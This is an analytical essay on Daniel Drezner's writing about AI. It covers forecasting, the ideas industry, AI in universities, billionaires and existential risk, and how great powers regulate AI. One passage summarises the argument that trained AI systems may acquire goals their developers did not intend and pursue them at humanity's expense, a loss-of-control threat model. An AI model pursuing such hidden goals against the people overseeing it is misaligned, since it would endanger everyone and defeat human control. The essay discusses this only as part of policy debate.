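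The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much faster timetable than Farrell's. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve. The paper is a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, not to Farrell or Drezner. But if the group is right, Farrell's research agenda is more urgent, because political scientists would have far less time to carry it out.

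### Public intellectuals and thought leaders

How seriously people take a forecast about AI depends partly on who makes it. Drezner wrote about the people who promote ideas in *The Ideas Industry* (2017), where he distinguishes public intellectuals from thought leaders. A public intellectual knows enough about many subjects to point out what is wrong with other people's ideas. A thought leader has one big idea and tries to convert the world to it. Drezner thinks public debate needs both, because criticism alone produces nothing new and new ideas are often wrong.

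Drezner argues that three changes have given thought leaders an advantage in the market for ideas. The public has lost trust in established authorities, so a professor's credentials count for less when criticizing a bad idea. Political polarization has created separate audiences that reward people for agreeing with them. Economic inequality has produced very rich patrons who fund conferences, think tanks and speeches, and tend to prefer a confident plan for changing the world to a list of objections.

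Many more people profit from promoting an idea than from showing that it is mistaken. This makes the market for ideas resemble a stock market without short sellers, the traders who make money when an overpriced share falls.

In August 2026 Drezner used two newspaper columns to show how unequal this market is. Hausmann, the Harvard economist who had written about the AI bubble in April, criticized the Trump administration's tariffs in a Financial Times column. It drew on more than twenty years of his research into "dark matter", his name for the invisible returns that American companies earn on their investments abroad. A few days later the newspaper added a note because Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft, and the paper's code forbids AI in the writing process.

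The reaction was harsh. The New York Post quoted a social media user who called the column possibly the worst "AI slop" in a major publication. It also quoted a University of Maine professor who complained that it would now be harder to persuade students to write for themselves. Drezner agrees that Hausmann clearly broke the rules, but he is less sure how serious the offense was. He cites Ren LaForme of Poynter, a journalism institute, who asked how using AI to shorten one's own column differs from using it to tighten a sentence.

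A week or two later the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a column in The Wall Street Journal, also written with the help of AI, that attacked the Treasury's intervention in the market for long-term government bonds. The attack carried weight because he had been a mentor to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This time the newspaper defended its author. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) quotes Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion section. Gigot wanted to know whether a piece contains the author's original argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". He said the paper had known Druckenmiller for many years and that nobody could doubt the opinion was his.

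In his essay, subtitled "Regarding the unequal terrain of the Ideas Industry", Drezner writes that the industry treated a professor's use of AI as an unpardonable sin, and he stresses how different the reactions to Hausmann and Druckenmiller were. The reactions did differ, but wealth is not the only possible cause. Hausmann broke the Financial Times's ban on AI in writing, while Druckenmiller published in the Journal's opinion section, which has no such ban. Readers may also hold professors to a higher standard because professors punish students for the same thing. A billionaire caught using AI at the Financial Times would be a cleaner comparison.

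Gigot's defense still helps Drezner's case. Hausmann would easily pass Gigot's test, because the argument was his own and he had spent two decades establishing his standing to make it, but his critics didn't apply that test to him.

### AI in universities

Drezner also has a practical interest in AI and writing because he helps set the rules at Fletcher. In the fall of 2023 he saw little reason for rules on AI. *How ChatGPT Has Not Changed My Plans for This Fall* argued that graduate students are adults who pay a lot for their courses and can waste the money if they like. He also believed that the students who understood the material least were the most likely to rely on AI and to miss its errors. He summarized the technology as "garbage in, garbage out", but conceded that he might have to reconsider if it improved.

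Drezner was answering Corey Robin, a political scientist at Brooklyn College, who had a good counterargument. Robin's daughter had got steadily better essays out of ChatGPT by asking it for improvements. Robin concluded that a student only has to recognize a good essay, and that even students who can't write a thesis statement can usually recognize one. If so, weak students could get good work out of AI, and the errors Drezner counted on to expose them would become rarer as the models improved.

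By August 2026 Drezner had come to consider AI extremely useful for academic research. He also sees it as a tempting way to skip the work that good research and writing require, and he still thinks that people without well-developed critical thinking will get mixed results from it at best. He observes that wary professors are moving from take-home assignments to handwritten and oral exams, and he is "extremely concerned" that the research paper will disappear as a result, because writing papers is a core part of most professions that require a graduate degree.

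Students used to learn to think by writing papers, and professors could tell from reading them whether the students had learned. AI has damaged the second purpose much more than the first, but an exam can replace only the second. Professors could preserve both by keeping the paper and questioning each student about it in person, though this would take considerable time.

### Founders with big ideas

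Technology founders often combine the roles of patron and thought leader. Drezner wrote about one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in October 2023, after Andreessen published a 5,000-word manifesto in praise of technology. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner recommends identifying which of a thought leader's claims are new, then checking whether those are true. He accepts Andreessen's claim that American power rests on technological strength, but thinks it is not new because some version of it has appeared in *Foreign Affairs* for a century. Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down is a form of murder, because AI would have prevented deaths. Two years later, Drezner called this a severe calculation that ignores many kinds of systemic risk.

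That later judgment comes from "The winner's intellectual curse", his essay in Atal, Taggart and colleagues' *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), which contains his most direct remarks on AI and human extinction. He argues that technology billionaires want control over the distant future as well as territory, because they think only they plan far enough ahead to save humanity. He finds this ironic, since companies rarely last. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest national economies of 1980 were.

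Many of these billionaires also spend heavily on extending their own lives. Drezner returned to this point in *On Monsters, Men, and Time Horizons* (2025), a newsletter post about Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein*. He sees a closer parallel between the billionaires and Frankenstein, who also wants to end death, than between generative AI and Frankenstein's creature, though he grants that the second comparison is easy to make.

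In the Atal and colleagues forum, Drezner lists existential-risk research centers funded partly with technology fortunes. Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for example, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn co-founded a similar center at Cambridge. Drezner objects that such centers emphasize unlikely disasters that would kill everyone over more likely ones that would not, and that many of them therefore rank AI above climate change. He traces these priorities to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future people matters as much as that of people alive now.

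To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that climate change kills three quarters of the world's 8 billion people, and a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the expected loss is 600 million lives from climate change and 80 million from AI, so climate change ranks first. Now suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Survivors of a climate disaster could rebuild, but extinction would prevent all of those future lives. The expected loss from AI then exceeds 10 billion lives, which puts AI first by a wide margin.

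The ranking also changes if the chance of extinction is higher. At 10 percent, AI's expected toll among people alive today is 800 million, which is more than the toll from climate change even without counting future people. Drezner calls these risks "low-probability", but in the essay he gives no estimate of his own and doesn't argue that the probability is low.

People who take the risk seriously mostly dispute that word. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we should expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. They say that developers can't specify exactly what goals the systems they train will acquire, and that a system much more capable than people would pursue those goals whether or not people survived. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise presents loss of control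 as the book's default outcome. The argument doesn't depend on longtermism. A critic can reject it by denying that such systems would have stable goals, or that developers would fail to notice bad ones in time.

In September 2026, nine months after Drezner's essay, the warnings reached a huge audience. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

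The political scientist Seva Gunitsky's response to these numbers partly supports Drezner. Nobody can calculate odds for an event with no past cases, so Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, treats such percentages as statements of personal confidence. The same objection applies to anyone who calls the odds low. Gunitsky also thinks that even a minuscule chance would deserve study given what is at stake, and he is surprised that so few in his field have studied it.

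Drezner also argues that rich founders are prone to groupthink because they seldom hear that they are wrong and talk mainly to one another. He quotes a member of Andreessen's private group chats who marveled at how far a small circle was coordinating opinion. This is a good reason to discount agreement among the founders, since they may have persuaded each other rather than reached the same view independently. But it has little bearing on who is right about AI. Drezner applies the argument both to longtermists, many of whom fear AI, and to "effective accelerationists" such as Andreessen, who want to speed it up, and groupthink can't show that both camps are mistaken about the danger. The argument also has little bearing on Coxon, who gave up a job at a leading company to disagree publicly with that company.

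Groupthink among the founders should, if anything, make a cautious person more worried. Drezner quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty". Coxon made much the same accusation, but against the companies building AI.

Drezner was skeptical of forecasts of catastrophe before these disputes. In *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis* (January 2023), he discussed the idea that a more interconnected world is open to an interconnected catastrophe. He called this a legitimate concern but denied that the reasoning behind it was ironclad. He has written a book on zombies and taught a course on the end of the world, so he doesn't dismiss such subjects as silly. His 2019 claim that societies adapt to frightening technologies reflects similar skepticism, but he doesn't give a view on the odds of extinction from AI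 in either the 2019 or the 2023 text.

By late September 2026 the alarm had spread to the top of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and setting common safety standards among democracies. The historian Niall Ferguson thought the sudden agreement was a bad sign. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) jokes that the probability of rational decision-making falls to zero once everyone is talking about an issue. His complaint resembles Drezner's about groupthink and has the same weakness, because people can also rush to agree on something true. Amodei's proposals would still need someone with the authority to enforce them.

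## Who sets the rules for AI: governments, companies and their owners

In Drezner's theory of regulation, the governments of large markets have the authority to enforce global rules. He argued in his 2007 book, *All Politics Is Global*, that the great powers still wrote the rules of the world economy. He counted only the United States and the European Union as great powers for this purpose, because they had the largest internal markets. Many scholars around 2000 had thought instead that globalization was moving power from states to corporations, activist networks and international organizations.

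Market size matters because companies will accept costly rules to keep selling in a big market. If a safety rule cost a company $1 billion a year, the company would comply if it earned $10 billion a year in the country that imposed the rule, but would leave if it earned only $200 million there. A large economy also depends less on foreign trade than a small one, so its government has less to fear when other governments threaten to close their markets to it.

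The largest powers get to set the rules, and domestic politics determines which rules they want. Common rules make trade easier. *Winter 2007 (21.4) Review* (2007), in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, points out that trade gives the great powers more reason to agree on such rules, while the businesses that would have to pay for the change fight it at home. Businesses that cannot escape their own government's rules can also press that government to make foreigners adopt the same ones.

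In the opening essay of a 2007 online debate about the book at Cato Unbound, Drezner called agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. He argued that rules they agree on will work even when smaller countries object, and that no international organization can make up for disagreement among them. Smaller countries still affect what kind of success or failure results, so there are four possible outcomes.

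| | Other governments' interests are close to those of a great power | Other governments' interests are far from those of the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonized standards: one set of rules that nearly everyone follows | Club standards: the great powers set rules in a small group and press the rest to comply |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each great power recruits followers for its own rules | Sham standards: governments sign common rules that nobody enforces |

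Drezner's example of club standards is international finance, where rich countries wrote rules against money laundering and then threatened to blacklist countries that ignored them. His example of rival standards is genetically modified food, which the United States welcomed and Europe restricted. Sham standards are the easiest to mistake for success. Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes them as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect.

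### The internet as a test case

Drezner (2004), in *The Global Governance of the Internet*, chose the internet because it looked like the hardest case for a theory about states, since engineers and companies had built most of it and information crossed borders at almost no cost. He found that outcomes differed by issue, depending on whether the great powers agreed.

The US and European governments agreed that the internet needed a single system of addresses. In 1998 the US government handed the management of domain names to ICANN, a private nonprofit organization in California. European officials thought the first American plan gave Washington too much control, and they won an advisory committee of governments and a role for the UN's intellectual property agency. But neither side wanted to give the job to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body in which every country has one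 vote. Drezner therefore saw ICANN as an example of governments delegating a task to a private body while keeping the power to intervene.

The great powers split over personal data. A 1995 European directive restricted transfers of data to countries with weak privacy laws, while the United States preferred to let companies regulate themselves. This led to rival standards and, in 2000, a compromise called Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles. The great powers disagreed even more over censorship. Governments that wanted to block political speech used their own filters, and any rule that satisfied both China and the United States would have been nearly meaningless.

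Later events mostly supported this analysis. The rivalry over privacy continued, as Europe's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and many countries copied the stricter European privacy law that took effect in 2018. The chapter *Internet Governance* (2015) recounts how governments of developing countries grew dissatisfied with ICANN's structure and priorities. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 countries signed a telecommunications treaty that gave governments a larger role but left ICANN in charge of domain names. Another 55 countries, including the United States and the EU's members, did not sign.

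ICANN itself is a harder case for Drezner. Milton Mueller, who later criticized the chip controls, objected at the Internet Governance Project (2007) that ICANN was a "radical and deliberate departure" from government by nations, and that the European Union was not a state either. The objection about the EU is weak, because the EU makes trade rules for its whole market much as a state would. In 2016 the United States gave up its contract with ICANN, and the organization has gone on running the address system without the contract, which strengthens Mueller's other objection. Drezner can answer that the United States gave up the contract by choice and that the great powers still wanted the system ICANN provides. To prove his theory wrong, ICANN would have to defy both the United States and the EU on something important and win.

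### What the theory predicts for AI

Drezner published the book fifteen years before ChatGPT, so its predictions about AI are inferences from his theory. The first adjustment is to count China as a great power. In the 2007 Cato Unbound debate, Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance then working in Singapore, told him that China and India would have to be decision-makers and not just "rule-takers". China's economy was then about a quarter the size of America's, and that ratio has since more than doubled. Drezner measures power by market size, so adding China doesn't require changing his theory.

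The EU wants AI to meet legal standards before people are exposed to it. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and sets requirements for risky ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general models must test them and report serious incidents. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, and the fine for a banned use can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The Act uses Drezner's mechanism, since companies must comply to get access to the European market.

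European preferences have also moved as Drezner would expect. After businesses complained about the cost, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI by up to sixteen months. Meta had already decided in 2024 to withhold some new models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that can sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere does not need to adopt European rules worldwide, so the rules of even a very large market may apply only there.

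China wants its AI industry to grow without loosening the Communist Party's control over information. Its 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An essay in the Taipei Times (2023) argued that this involves a trade-off, because censorship removes material developers could use for training. The loss does not seem to have held Chinese developers back much. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer observes that start-ups already make wide use of Chinese models, which are cheaper than American ones and increasingly competitive with them.

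American policy has mostly favored fewer rules. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reported that Trump resisted calls for a slowdown despite the alarm of September 2026 and lashed out at Anthropic.

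Under Drezner's theory, interests this far apart rule out both harmonized and club standards for regulating AI products. The theory predicts rival standards if other countries find one of the three models attractive, and there is some evidence that they do. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, singles out "high-impact" uses much as the European law does. All three powers are also trying to win other countries over. In 2025, the Trump administration set up a program to export complete packages of American AI technology, and China proposed a world AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai.

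When governments try to set rules for the whole world at once, they are more likely to produce sham standards. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, the EU and more than two dozen other countries agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything about it. A year later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is more promising because both governments plainly want it, but neither can verify that the other is keeping it.

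*AI's shadow global governance*, published in Arab News, is more hopeful, arguing that the rivals have more in common than their rhetoric suggests. Its author leads a team that uses computational methods to trace connections among national and multilateral AI strategies. Shared language could be a first step toward shared rules, but sham standards would produce it too, since governments that disagree about substance find it easiest to agree on words such as "safe" and "trustworthy". If Beijing and Washington began to penalize their own companies for the same failures, that would be stronger evidence against the prediction of rival standards.

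### The bills in Congress

The prediction depends on what the great powers want, and American preferences may be changing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

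The proposals in Congress differ widely in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

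Schiff's bill would make American law stricter than Europe's in one respect, because the AI Act doesn't require prior approval for general models. Drezner's theory suggests that American developers, unable to escape the approval process, would then have a strong reason to demand that foreign competitors face something similar, and that Washington would start trying to export its rules. Europe might well go along. Under Drezner's 2007 list of great powers, their agreement would be a concert, and the two could impose club standards on everyone else, but if China is added to the list, they would be one large bloc facing another.

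Bremmer argues for a global referee because he thinks rules made by one country cannot work when users can switch to a cheaper model from another. A US–EU club could still keep unapproved Chinese models out of official use and off the major cloud services, but it would struggle to stop people from running downloaded copies. Bremmer and Drezner agree that the US and EU would need China's cooperation to control those copies. Under Drezner's theory, a referee would have no power until the great powers wanted one.

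### What companies know and governments don't

All of this assumes that governments understand AI well enough to regulate it. In *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), an account of a Stanford podcast, the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart warns that private companies increasingly hold the expertise in frontier technology, which creates blind spots in national defense. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, likewise judge that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. Florini made a version of this objection in 2007, when she told Drezner that governments were no longer the only regulators.

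A company can know far more than a government and still have to obey it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from the company's most powerful models. The government needed neither a new law nor its own engineers to do this. Anthropic complied by disabling access. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, calls the result a de facto ban and says he had to write without the model, though in theory the order left US citizens free to use it.

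The Pentagon had less success with the same company that spring. It wanted a contract that allowed the use of Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk to national security. Rosen (2026), who directs Oxford's program on cyber and technology policy, calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. It was a show of force, but punishing a supplier doesn't provide the product the government wanted to buy, and the government would not have needed to bargain if it could have built an equivalent model itself.

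A government therefore needs far more expertise to direct a company than to stop one. In Drezner's theory, governments can handle this by delegating. With ICANN, for example, the great powers let private experts manage the domain name system and stepped in when they disliked the result. But delegation works only if the government can judge the result. Domain name failures are obvious because websites stop loading, whereas a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until somebody uses it. The developer is usually the one best placed to find that ability and the one with the most to lose by reporting it.

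Independent testing, which Zegart also discusses, would reduce that gap, and so would the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act. But the Commerce Department would have to recruit those evaluators, and the companies can pay far more. If governments cannot hire or train enough people to check what developers tell them, the great powers might all agree on a rule and still fail to make it work. That would contradict Drezner's claim that agreement among them is sufficient, but not his claim that it is necessary.

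### The owners' influence

In Drezner's theory, rich owners affect global rules through domestic politics, by shaping what their own government wants, as farmers and banks do. This describes the American case quite well. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, championed Trump's order against state AI laws while serving as his AI adviser. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, raised more than $100 million in 2025 from backers including Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In response, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation.

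The owners want opposite things, so money alone can't explain which side wins, and elected officials still have a choice to make. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution either. He worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to restrain it. For instance, an approval process so expensive that only the biggest developers can afford it would protect them from new competitors.

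If a handful of owners decided what Washington wanted, that would not refute Drezner's theory, because the rules would still come from a state with a large market. But the theory would be less informative, because it would credit the United States with rules that the owners had chosen. The best test is a case where the government and the leading companies want different things. The June ban went against Anthropic, but Anthropic was already out of favor with the administration. A costly rule imposed on the president's allies in the industry would be stronger evidence that the state is in charge.

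Drezner noted in his 2025 essay on technology billionaires that great companies rarely last. The laws they prompt can last longer. In 1995 a court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for what its users posted. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which shields websites from most such lawsuits and still protects Meta and Google long after Prodigy disappeared.
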